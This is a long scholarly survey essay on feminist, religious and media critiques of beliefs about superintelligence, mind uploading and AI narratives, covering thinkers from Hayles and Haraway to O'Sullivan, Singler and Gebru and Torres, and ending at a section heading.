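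The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles has traced how the idea of a mind without a body came to seem scientific. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) opens with a scene from Moravec's *Mind Children*, in which a robot surgeon reads a patient's brain layer by layer and copies it into a computer, where the patient wakes up. To understand how anyone could believe this, Hayles studied the cybernetics conferences that began in New York in 1946. The mathematician Claude Shannon had measured the information in a message by how improbable the message is, regardless of its meaning or medium, which is very useful for designing telephone lines. The British physicist Donald MacKay wanted to define information partly by how it changes the person who receives it, but that was much harder to measure, and Shannon's definition prevailed. Hayles thinks people went from measuring information without regard to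 its medium to imagining that it needs no medium, and finally to imagining that a person is such information.

She connects this with an older picture of the free individual, generally a European man, who owned his body much as he owned his land. She would like people to use information technology while accepting that they will die and that they depend on a material world.

Moravec could answer that an upload would not be disembodied, because it would run on hardware and need electricity. He holds that a person stays the same over time because the pattern of processes in the head and body continues, even though the body constantly replaces its material. He may be wrong, and the copy might be somebody else or nobody. But that is a question about brains and personal identity, and philosophers' past views of women don't settle it.

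In *Enhancement for All?*, DeBaets (2011) disputes Hughes's definition of a person. Hughes follows John Locke in defining a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection, and infers that some humans are not persons. DeBaets replies that "in a very real sense, I am a body", so a definition that mentions only the intellect ignores the body that reasoning grows out of. She also points out that powerful men have used the demand for reason to exclude women, Africans and disabled people, claiming that they had too little of it or the wrong kind.

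If DeBaets is right that she is a body, uploading could not save her, whatever its inventors' motives. The history of exclusion cannot show that she is right, but it does give a reason for caution about the law. If rights depended on reasoning ability and some people could buy more of it, everyone else's rights might be in question. DeBaets also worries that an employer could one day require a brain implant for a job in network engineering, so that people would be free to refuse only if they could do without the job. She is not hostile to new technology and thinks robots might one day count as persons, but she wants all humans to count as persons too.

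The separation of mind from body has also supported arguments for the equality of the sexes. In 1673 the French philosopher François Poullain de la Barre took the idea from Descartes and argued that the mind has no sex, so women could study and govern as well as men.

Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur and transgender woman, reasons rather like Poullain. She wants minds to leave the body partly so that nobody's sex decides how they live. *Imagining Techno-Transcendence* (Hoyle, 2024), a doctoral thesis in sociology, quotes her hope of moving from "a history of biological limits" to "a future of cultural choice". Hoyle objects that Rothblatt treats race and sex as things a person can discard. One of Rothblatt's books likens the division of the sexes to apartheid, and its cover shows her computer-generated alter ego, a Black woman. Hoyle has a fair complaint about how easily a wealthy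 white author can set aside other people's history, but Rothblatt's reasons for wanting to outlive her body still resemble Poullain's thinking.

### Creation without mothers

Other critics argue that men have long imagined making living things without women, and that projects to build artificial minds carry on this wish. They say the builders describe their work as creation or birth but never mention a mother.

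Noble gives the religious version of this argument in his appendix, "A Masculine Millennium". He thinks the medieval clergy who hoped to regain what Adam had lost pictured it as Eden before Eve. Hoyle repeats Noble's observation that a project for manned spaceflight, the seed programs of artificial life and the composite human genome were all informally called Adam. But people naming the first of something may think of Adam without thinking of Eve, though Noble might reply that this is his point. He can explain why so few women were present more easily than he can show that the men wanted them absent. Law and medicine also excluded women for centuries, but that isn't usually taken as evidence that the men in those professions wanted to give birth.

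In the 1990s the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among artificial life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. They wrote small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space in a computer's memory, and some of them believed the programs were alive. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), Helmreich argues that the researchers pictured the programmer as a male god planting a seed in passive matter, although many of them were atheists. He also compares the programs on their screens with ultrasound images of foetuses. Such images, in a passage Hoyle quotes, "assume the existence of the entities they purport to represent". The comparison is a good one because someone watching a lively pattern on a screen can easily forget to ask whether it is alive.

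Hoyle extends the argument to uploading and to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later technology will revive them. She borrows the "self-birthing man" from Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science. In Hoyle's reading, this man enters the freezer or the computer as if it were a womb and comes out adult and improved. The pandemic prevented her from observing transhumanist gatherings in the United States as she had planned, so her evidence comes mainly from books, talks, films and other people's fieldwork. She cites the anthropologist Tiffany Romain, who studied cryonics in America and found that women made up less than a quarter of the members of Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona. Most of them were the wives, partners, daughters or mothers of a man who had joined first.

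Romain's figure shows that men take the lead in buying this kind of hope, but not what they want from it. The figure would be the same if the members were simply men who feared death and had money to spare.

The metaphor of birth also fits some projects better than others. Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and Good wrote of a "baby Newton", so both men described offspring without a mother, although Good's argument does not depend on that image. An upload, if all went well, would continue the life of someone whom a woman had already borne, which is more like a heart transplant than a birth.

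It is hard to say what would count as evidence against a hidden motive of this kind. Hoyle notes that when Bostrom imagines someone becoming posthuman, he calls that person "she". She argues that this lets men imagine themselves as something else, in a female form they can later discard. But she also cites the linguist Dale Spender, who complained that writers use "he" as if the normal human being were male. If Bostrom had written "he", he would have been open to that complaint instead. Many philosophers of his generation write "she" to avoid the old default, so his choice of pronoun is very weak evidence of such a motive.

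A researcher could test the idea of womb envy by checking whether men who envy pregnancy are keener on uploading than other men who fear death just as much. Steinhart didn't attempt this, and a magazine review was hardly the place for it, but without such a test his diagnosis is a guess.

Feminists also disagree about whether creation without mothers would be bad for women. In *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), Shulamith Firestone argued that childbearing lay at the root of women's oppression and that artificial reproduction could free them from it. Hoyle concedes that Rothblatt wants something similar. Rothblatt imagines growing bodies outside the womb and creating digital people who would combine the minds of two parents.

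Hoyle is most concerned with the history and the power behind the technology. She draws on Angela Davis, who points out that American slaveholders separated childbearing from motherhood long before any laboratory could. They made enslaved women bear children as a source of labour and denied them the status of mothers. An artificial womb might free women or make them easier to ignore, depending on who owns it and who pays for it. Critics who object only that it replaces a woman overlook these questions of ownership and funding.

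### The people who do the caring

*The End of Man* (2018), by the media theorist Joanna Zylinska, is mainly about the Anthropocene, a proposed geological age shaped by humans, and treats AI as one of several promised rescues. She argues that people who tell stories about the end of humanity say "humanity" but mean one kind of man, who is white, Western and culturally Christian. In her account, he has damaged the planet and expects to escape the consequences by moving to Mars or by using AI to become something like a god. Either way, he ends up improved and the people he relied on are left out of the story. Zylinska concludes that both the catastrophe and the rescue flatter him. She would start instead from the fact that everyone depends on others and can be hurt by them.

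One of Zylinska's examples is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that the human race had no future unless it went into space. The public saw Hawking as a pure mind in a body that could not move. Zylinska draws on Hélène Mialet, who described the computer, speech synthesiser, assistants and nurses that made his work possible. Mialet did not think he was a special case, because other great scientists had wives, secretaries and cleaners who were easier to overlook. Hayles had found a similar case at the cybernetics conferences, where the men discussed information as separate from any body while Janet Freed, a conference assistant, made sure their talk got onto paper.

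Zylinska also discusses the biologist Craig Venter, whose team announced in 2010 that it had made a synthetic genome that was reproducing. The environmental writer Mark Lynas retold this as a new Genesis in which Man says "Let there be life". But the team had put the genome into an existing bacterial cell after removing the cell's own DNA, and much of what made the result alive came from that cell. This is a better example of creation without a mother than most in the literature on uploading, because anyone can check the cell's contribution, which Lynas's version plays down.

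Cryonics also fits the argument well. Romain found that members talked about taking control of their own bodies, yet few people depend on others as much as someone who has been frozen. Somebody, most often a wife, has to tell Alcor that the member is dying, and others have to keep the flask cold indefinitely.

None of this shows whether the danger is real. Hawking feared nuclear war and engineered viruses, which would kill nurses as well as physicists. A man could underrate the help he receives and still be right about those threats. The pattern Zylinska describes also depends on a rescue, which some warnings don't include. In the outcome that writers like Yudkowsky most want to prevent, a machine kills everyone, including billionaires, and no improved Man emerges. Zylinska sees the same possibility in the story of the Anthropocene, which she calls a kind of "great leveller" because the rich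 would perish along with the poor. That is hard to reconcile with her claim that talk of apocalypse serves to protect the man at its centre.

Her criticism is stronger against plans than against forecasts. Elon Musk told a congress in Mexico in 2016 that humanity could either stay on Earth and eventually die out or become a multi-planetary species. Anyone who accepts that choice has little reason to ask who will look after the people who stay, or what the money might have done for them. It is also reasonable to ask the designer of a Mars colony, or of a computer running uploaded minds, who will do the maintenance.

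### Feminists who want the technology

Hoyle took the idea of the self-birthing man from Haraway, but Haraway does not oppose machines. She ends her 1985 manifesto on cyborgs by saying she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess. She liked the image of the cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine, because it has no Eden to go back to and no father to restore one. She rejected both the hope that technology will bring back Adam and the reply, popular with some feminists at the time, that women should side with nature against technology. In *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), she is as impatient with what she calls a "comic faith in technofixes" as with people who say it is too late to make anything better.

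Cyberfeminist artists and writers were more enthusiastic. In *Zeros + Ones* (1997), Sadie Plant argued that women had been part of computing all along, and connected it with weaving, telephone exchanges and Ada Lovelace, who wrote about programming in the 1840s. In 2015 a collective called Laboria Cuboniks published a manifesto for xenofeminism, which ends with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Xenofeminists want women and transgender people to control hormones, reproductive technology and software themselves. The xenofeminist Helen Hester uses the Del-Em as a model. It is a simple suction device that American feminists designed in 1971 so that women could extract a period, or end an early pregnancy, without a doctor. These writers are a good counterexample to the idea that wanting to alter the body is itself a male wish, but they give no support to Moravec, since using a device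 like the Del-Em doesn't involve leaving the body behind.

Barr (2013), in *Creating Room For A Singularity of Our Own*, accepts that the singularity is coming and wants women to have a place in it. She found that Kurzweil discusses gender on only two pages of *The Singularity Is Near*, and that two of the thirty-four keynote speakers at a 2013 conference on the technological future of human evolution were women. That same month, a television host discussed the singularity with two men and a robot replica of the dead novelist Philip K. Dick. Barr objects that living women have sometimes had less of a place in such discussions than dead white men. Her figures are good evidence about who gets to speak about the singularity, but not evidence against the forecast itself.

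Calling disembodiment male can imply that women are by nature closer to the body and the earth. That accepts the factual claim of the philosophers who ranked women lower and disputes only the ranking. Steinhart comes close to making the same claim when he contrasts men who love machines with women who love the body. Calling disembodiment male can also lead critics to overlook women who took part in transhumanism. DeBaets writes of the early Californian transhumanists that "they were men", yet her footnote on the futuristic names they adopted includes Nancie Clark, who became Natasha Vita-More.

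Hoyle and Zylinska take care to avoid this. Hoyle looks for the social relations that produce the wish to leave the body, which she says is not "some essentialist quirk" of white men. But she calls it unproductive to ask why some women share the wish. Zylinska says she would much rather quote Barack Obama than Sarah Palin on healthcare, and adds that rule by women would not guarantee a happy ending.

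Fewer women than men are drawn to mind uploading, and it is safer to explain this by the work women do than by their nature. Women have done most of the washing, feeding and nursing, so more of them have had reason to notice how much care bodies need. If this explanation is right, the gap should be smaller where men do more of the caring, and male nurses should also have doubts about uploading. Surveys can measure the gap, but to explain it, researchers would also have to ask respondents how much caring they do.

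## Studies of fiction, film and the press

The religious and feminist critics worked mostly from books and articles, but far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Moravec. Media theorists study the stories that reach this wider audience. They argue that most people met AI in a story long before they used it, and that such stories affect what people expect of the technology, which projects they fund and what they fear.

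Newspapers were printing frightening stories about computers almost as soon as there were computers. When a pilot version of Turing's ACE computer went on public display, the British press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", according to a blog post by Oxford University Press (2018). Decades later, Emilia Javorsky, who works at an institute that tries to steer technology away from disaster, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also named *The Terminator* most often when they discussed what shapes the public's idea of AI. But they were giving an opinion about other people, and nobody had measured the film's effect.

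Some researchers think the stories also influence the people who build and fund AI. Kerry McInerney, who studies gender and technology at Cambridge, says films have "quite a direct influence" on scientists and venture capitalists, in remarks published by St John's College, Cambridge. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, her colleague Kanta Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov devised to make plots work. The reference shows that the report's writers knew the stories, but they might have made the same recommendations without them.

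### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn against them. Cave and Dihal think control links each hope to its fear.

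In a lecture, Dihal attributes the pairing to projection. To imagine a machine that fulfils our hopes, we have to give it humanlike qualities, and those qualities would also allow it to refuse. This explains well why robot servants so often go wrong in stories. But the problem may not depend on projection. A machine that can run a household without supervision can also run it badly, whether or not anyone pictured it as a person. Storytellers may have noticed a real trade-off between how much a machine can do alone and how far its owner controls it.

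The scheme fits Kurzweil, who hopes for a much longer life, better than it fits Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worries about a machine that destroys humanity while pursuing some unrelated goal, much as builders destroy an ants' nest without having anything against ants. Such a machine isn't rebelling, so classing his argument as "uprising", alongside *The Terminator*, makes it seem more familiar than it is.

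In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with critics and writers to select 115 fictional AI systems and classify them by nine characteristics. They warn that science fiction is often technically inaccurate and recommend it mainly as a guide to how people might react to new machines.

### Women who make AI in films

In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues counted the characters whom films present as makers of AI. They began with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. AI featured in 142 of them, and 86 of those showed or mentioned its maker. Of the 116 makers they found, only nine, or 8%, were female: seven women, an alien in a *Transformers* film and an emoji. The earliest female maker was Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997).

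Cave and colleagues compare the 8% with their figure of 22% for women's share of the real AI workforce, and conclude that films exaggerate the imbalance. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a century of films against the workforce of about 2020. Six of the nine female makers appeared between 2013 and 2018, so recent films may be closer to the real share. The imbalance is greater among the 38 makers the researchers classed as geniuses, 37 of whom were male. They cite experiments in which people associated brilliance with men, and others in which women lost interest in fields that seemed to demand brilliance, so such films may well put some women off a career in AI.

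Cave and colleagues also tested, in effect, the feminist argument about creation without mothers. In 19 of the 86 films (22%), a man fulfils some desire by making a humanlike AI. They call this "womb envy" and cite the mathematician James Lighthill, who raised the idea in a critical 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. By their count, the man replaces someone he has lost in nine films, makes an ideal lover in five and copies himself in six. But grief and lust explain most of these plots at least as well as envy of childbirth does. The men who copy themselves come closest to Haraway's self-birthing man.

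A count like this shows which stories are available. Someone picturing an AI inventor will think of Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, more easily than of any woman, and a screenwriter may do the same. The causes of the imbalance are harder to establish. *Who makes AI?*, the journal version of the study, suggests that films may reflect inequality in real laboratories, that they rely on old plots about male creators, and that men direct nearly all of them (none of the 142 films had a woman as its sole director).

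The count is even weaker evidence of why an engineer believes a forecast. She may have loved *Iron Man* as a child and still expect superintelligence because of test results she saw last week. To separate the two influences, a researcher would have to find out whether engineers who grew up watching such films forecast differently from colleagues who didn't, or whether engineers change their forecasts when the test results change.

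### The thinking machine in popular science

In 1993, the computer historian C. Dianne Martin blamed the press for the idea of the computer as an "awesome thinking machine" and said that computer scientists had tried to counteract it. Natale and Ballatore disagree in *Imagining the thinking machine*, because they found leading researchers promoting the idea themselves.

One study examined articles from the 1950s to the early 1970s in two magazines read by scientists and engineers, *Scientific American* and the British *New Scientist*. The researchers collected 1,240 articles from the first and about 600 from the second, and read about 100 from each closely. Writers often described machines in human terms. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in 1955 that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between man and a machine. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot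 Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch.

The writers also treated present failures as future successes. In 1964 one writer was sure that a single computer would control the traffic in the busiest parts of cities within twenty years. Another article suggested that AI might help to cure cancer, because cancer could be described as an error in a feedback system. But sceptics wrote in the same pages during the most optimistic years. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it.

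Natale and Ballatore conclude that the critics helped to keep the myth alive, since an argument about whether machines can think attracts attention to both sides. They compare this with parapsychology, where the quarrel between believers and sceptics has sustained the subject. The comparison explains why people kept talking about AI through the series of failures and revivals described in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023). But it leaves out the fact that computer scientists could settle some of their arguments by building things. In 1973 *New Scientist* reported that a program able to beat an international chess master was still a long way off, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion in a match.

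Their evidence is good on who spread the myth but weaker on how common it was, because they give examples of each habit of writing without saying how many articles contained it. Ridenour's skyscraper also shows that a technical objection can become badly outdated, since he based his calculation on vacuum tubes, which engineers soon replaced.

### What newspapers teach about AI

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed articles about AI published in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. They found that coverage remained more optimistic than pessimistic, even as particular worries grew. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises their results as growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. This is closer to what they wrote than the summary in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), which describes a move from largely optimistic coverage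 to more critical reporting.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked what lessons news stories about AI teach. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same outlets whose main subject was not AI. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each article in a sentence, reduce it to two or three keywords and classify the article as negative, neutral or positive. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 of the AI articles and found most of them relevant.

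The North American stories were more cautionary than the rest. Their morals contained more words such as "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", and fewer such as "progress" and "cooperation". About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at about 41%.

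Piper and Pearman then compared how often articles carried a cautionary moral. Such morals were 15 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions, but the gap fell to 5 points when they adjusted for how negative the North American articles were. This adjustment probably goes too far. An article warning that AI is dangerous is bound to sound negative, so adjusting for negativity also removes some of the worry about AI. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, and critics should be cautious about treating frightening headlines about AI as signs of a special dread.

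Dread of AI may not be universal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found plenty of national pride and almost no mention of risk. Government control could explain that as easily as culture could. English-language newspapers are a poor guide to what most people in China or the Middle East read.

### Myth, parody and apocalypse

The counts do not show what the stories mean to the people who tell them, so scholars have to interpret them. Vincent Mosco, a Canadian sociologist, called the awe that surrounds new computer technology the "digital sublime". In *The Digital Sublime* (2004) he compared the excitement over the internet with earlier excitement over the telegraph, electricity and radio, each of which people had expected to bring peace or abolish distance. Mosco thought such stories matter because they lift people out of the banality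 of everyday life, and that technologies become most powerful later, when everyone takes them for granted.

Natale and Ballatore quote Mosco's line that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". A scholar studying why a story spreads can reasonably set aside whether it is true. But a reader who takes "myth" in its everyday sense may conclude that the story is false, and Mosco's own examples don't support that conclusion. Electricity did not bring world peace, but it did transform ordinary life, as people had expected.

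In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor builds a seductive robot double of the saintly Maria, and the double leads the workers into a riot. *Artificial women* reports that the critic Andreas Huyssen, in an influential essay, argued that the film projects men's fear of women's sexuality onto technology, which also threatens to escape men's control. This reading of the film is persuasive, because Lang could have given the robot any shape and chose a dancing woman. Good's ultraintelligent machine has no sex or shape, so applying the same reading to it would require other evidence.

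Singularity fiction often deals with religion openly. In *The Rapture of the Nerds*, by Doctorow and Stross, most people have left Earth to live as software, and a Welsh potter who hates technology serves on a jury that decides which of their inventions to let back in. In stories of this kind, humanity has supposedly purified itself of bodies, prejudice and superstition, and religion survives as a useless leftover. The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has written about religion in the novel, reads the parody as a warning to readers about dangers they face now, and observes that the singularity is itself something people believe in. The joke depends on readers noticing the resemblance to religion, so critics who find the Rapture in the book are finding something the novelists put there deliberately.

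Thelot proposes a more general pattern with six stages: the world is in a bad state, a prophet gives warning, a time of suffering follows, humanity's survival is in doubt, a higher power intervenes, and utopia arrives. In the AI version, the bad state is our imperfect bodies and minds, the suffering is mass unemployment, and the saviour is the researcher who makes superintelligence safe. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than for policy.

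The pattern fits partly because Thelot combines the optimists' utopia with the pessimists' danger. Thelot's secular example, in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, also undermines the conclusion. If an astronomer reported such an asteroid tomorrow, the story would fit the pattern very well, but a sensible government would check the orbit rather than dismiss the report as an expression of ancient anxieties.

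Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. These failures are a good reason to distrust people who name a date for the end. They are less informative than they look about whether the world could end, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction.

### Who gains from inevitability

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses less on anxieties about AI than on who profits from them. He argues that the heads of AI companies warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity while also saying that its arrival is inevitable. People who accept both claims will want someone careful to build it first, and the companies offer themselves for that role. In his account, they become "humanity's reluctant guardians", with a claim to enormous investment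 and little outside control. O'Sullivan calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability". He thinks it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic management and moderators who view violent images so that a system can learn to filter them.

This is a claim about what the story does, and some of his evidence supports it. Investors do pay more for a company that might build humanity's last invention. But he also says this frightening story helps companies avoid regulation, and some of his own evidence suggests otherwise. He complains that the 2023 US executive order on AI put its most forceful obligations on the developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government and demonstrate that their models were safe.

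O'Sullivan also discusses the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back. He says Microsoft's money decided the outcome and the talk of saving humanity was set aside. If so, the company's power came from its investors and staff, and the story about superintelligence mattered less than the rest of his essay suggests. O'Sullivan also traces that story through Good and von Neumann, neither of whom had an AI company to finance. Commercial interest therefore can't explain where the idea came from, though it may explain why it spread so widely after 2015.

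Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked for the same function in company writing by comparing two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand. Barkett found that both men make prophecies while denying that they are prophets, treat the arrival of human-level AI as the next step in history, admit risks within a hopeful story, and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable. Since the two companies compete and have reasons to sound different, Barkett attributes the similarities mainly to the position they share.

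That may be right, but former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, so the shared habits could have come from working at the same company. Barkett also had no comparison group. If an astronomer writing about space telescopes or a campaigner writing about solar power used all four habits, the habits would be better evidence about hopeful essays than about AI companies. Barkett acknowledges that reading the essays cannot show whether they persuaded anybody.

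Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied a wider group of AI executives and looked for "excessive trust" in technology's power to solve social problems. An analysis of the executives' language can't show whether their trust is excessive, because that depends on how much trust the technology deserves.

Defenders of the prediction can reply to these critiques that a claim may be both useful to the people who make it and true. A company that sells flood barriers gains from a forecast of floods, but the forecast may still be right. O'Sullivan more or less grants the point when he says that his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether such an intelligence arrives. The sociologists of science on whom Natale and Ballatore draw go further. They insist that true and false beliefs be explained by the same kinds of cause, which means that finding a social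 cause for a belief does not settle whether it is true.

A speaker's interest is still a good reason to ask for other evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that many AI researchers regarded the company heads' forecasts as marketing spin, and noted that such forecasts help to justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A prediction from someone raising money for superintelligence is not enough reason to accept the date they give. Academics who play the forecasts down may have interests too, since they compete with the companies for staff and attention. Both groups' claims can be checked against what the machines can do.

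If the function claim is right, the prediction may be more likely to come true. O'Sullivan says that forecasts of superintelligence attract money and researchers, which narrows the range of possible futures toward the one forecast. Moore's law held partly because chip makers treated it as a target and planned their research to meet it. If superintelligence is possible, a story that attracts so much money and talent should bring it nearer.

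## Fieldwork and testimony from believers and AI developers

Films and newspapers show which stories about AI people encounter, but not why anyone believes them. To learn why, researchers have to spend time with believers, as a few anthropologists have. Some former believers have written about themselves, and since 2024 AI developers have said a good deal about their hopes and fears.

### A student conference and a web forum

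Beth Singler, the anthropologist who read *The Rapture of the Nerds* as a warning, studied one group that looked forward to a transformed humanity and another that feared a machine. The hopeful group was a philosophical society founded by undergraduates. In March 2016 Singler attended its two-day conference at an old British university and joined in the discussions. Fifty or sixty people came on the busier day, about four men for every woman, and most were young white students of philosophy or science. A speaker she calls E told them they had a duty to end suffering in every creature that can feel, partly by redesigning people to be happier from birth. When someone brought up *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content, E answered that happier people would be more active and want to explore. The discussion turned to a future among the stars in which the Earth would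 be disposable.

The society also hoped to find one ultimate rule to guide all other moral decisions. When Singler suggested in a group for newcomers that this sounded rather like talk about God, she was met with a strong denial. She thinks such groups may draw on religious language without noticing. Perhaps they do, but students of Kant also look for a supreme moral principle, and their search can be explained without a theory of the apocalypse.

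The frightened group she studied was LessWrong, the web forum on rational thinking that Yudkowsky founded. She read its discussions without joining in. In 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting copies of them in a simulation. People called the idea Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature that is deadly to look at, because just hearing about the machine was supposed to put you at risk. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage" and banned the subject. Some members said they had come across the same idea in Sunday school.

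Singler explains the fear by adapting the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as matter out of place. Singler suggests that people grow anxious when they meet a mind where they did not expect one. This fits another of her examples, the nervous jokes about *The Terminator* on Twitter after the company Boston Dynamics released a video of a robot leaping over obstacles. It fits the Basilisk less well, because nobody had met that mind. The people it frightened were reacting to an argument about punishment, and their fear was much closer to a fear of hell.

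The Basilisk is good evidence that some people on the forum felt something like religious dread. It doesn't show how many did, and Yudkowsky said he hoped the reasoning was wrong. In the forum's own 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered held no religious views, although only 30% came from families without any. A critic could argue that AI filled the gap left by religion, but many young atheists in 2016 had religious parents, including those who had never thought about AI.

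### People who expect to live for ever

The anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among American immortalists, people who hope to live indefinitely through medicine, cryonics or uploading. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he argues that their hopes come out of secular thought itself. They believe, on scientific grounds, that they have no soul, that nothing follows death and that the universe has no purpose, but they have minds they don't want to lose. They respond by thinking of the self as information, which might leave the body and take part in a larger cosmic development.

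Farman and Geraci both treat immortality as central to belief in the singularity, but they offer competing explanations for the belief. If it comes from Christian ideas about the end of the world, as in Geraci's account, it should be most common where those ideas are still strong. If it comes from the loss of an afterlife, as in Farman's, it should appeal most to people who no longer expect one, whatever their family's religion.

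The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn fits both accounts. In 2006, a few years after she had left Bible school and stopped believing in God, a bartender at the Chicago jazz club where she worked lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil divided evolution into epochs that led to the singularity, much as her teachers had divided history into stages that led to the return of Christ. She carried the book everywhere and hid it from other people. Later she read Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and began to wonder whether Christ was the programmer's avatar in it. She searched her old study Bible for signs of the coming machines, and eventually had to avoid the subject.

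O'Gieblyn says she missed the Christian story more than she missed God, because without it she no longer felt that time was leading anywhere. Her testimony is far better evidence of a motive than any likeness between Kurzweil's book and the Book of Revelation, because she can report what his book did for her. But she is one person, who was unwell and lonely at the time, and she looked for the parallels because she already knew the theology. A reader who came to Kurzweil from electrical engineering might have skipped the parts that kept her awake.

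For some believers, the singularity does not replace a lost faith. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes an interview with Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who sells health supplements and regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church for the worship of an AI godhead, closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, sees such cases as the most visible signs of a general tendency in the technology industry. He thinks people turn to religious patterns because life is short and they cannot control it. That is probably true of Cannon, whose father died of cancer at the age Cannon had reached at the time of the interview. But people who openly call their technology a religion are weak evidence about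 the beliefs of colleagues who deny having such a religion.

### Communities that share their beliefs

Belief also depends on community. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions through which a community worried about advanced AI produces and passes on knowledge. They argue that the same network of people recruits newcomers, sets the questions, and funds and judges the answers, so that moral conviction and claims to knowledge support each other. Members then take these ideas into jobs in companies, universities and government.

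Ten researchers who learned to think about AI on the same forum are not ten independent witnesses. That doesn't make them wrong, since climate scientists also train one another, review one another's papers and end up agreeing. It would help to know whether people outside the network reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and whether those inside it reward disagreement.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to this movement, group seven outlooks under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread mind through the universe, effective altruists try to do the most good with a given amount of money, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace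 the bundle to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. They argue that its promise of a perfected humanity drives the race to build AI that can do everything, and that smaller systems for particular jobs would be safer.

Some of the links are well supported. Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and both Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. But the label joins people who disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy. Some want AI built as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky wants its development stopped. Hughes, a socialist, has spent years arguing with the libertarians in his own movement, and many effective altruists mainly give money for malaria nets.

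Gebru and Torres reply that AI enthusiasts and those alarmed by AI share a goal, because both think AI that obeyed us would bring utopia. This is fair in Yudkowsky's case. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) opens with him, and Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, quotes his view that anyone who imagines a future "worse than mansions with robotic servants for everyone" is not being ambitious enough. But showing that a particular engineer has the same hope requires evidence about that engineer, beyond a shared history.

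Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, calls the whole outlook an ideology of technological salvation. He says it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve and suits an industry that must keep growing. He also criticizes the plans themselves, arguing that Mars is a dreadful place to live and that exponential trends end. These objections don't depend on whether the people who support the plans want salvation.

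Farrell compares the modern believers with the alchemists who promised endless youth and riches to Rudolf II, the Holy Roman Emperor, and emptied his treasury. The comparison is a good warning to investors but less reliable as a prediction, because making gold turned out to be possible. Freud had allowed that the alchemists' wish might come true, and in 1980 physicists used a particle accelerator to turn another metal into gold, though the alchemists were wrong about the method and the date, and the process cost far more than the gold was worth.

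### The hopeful essays of 2024

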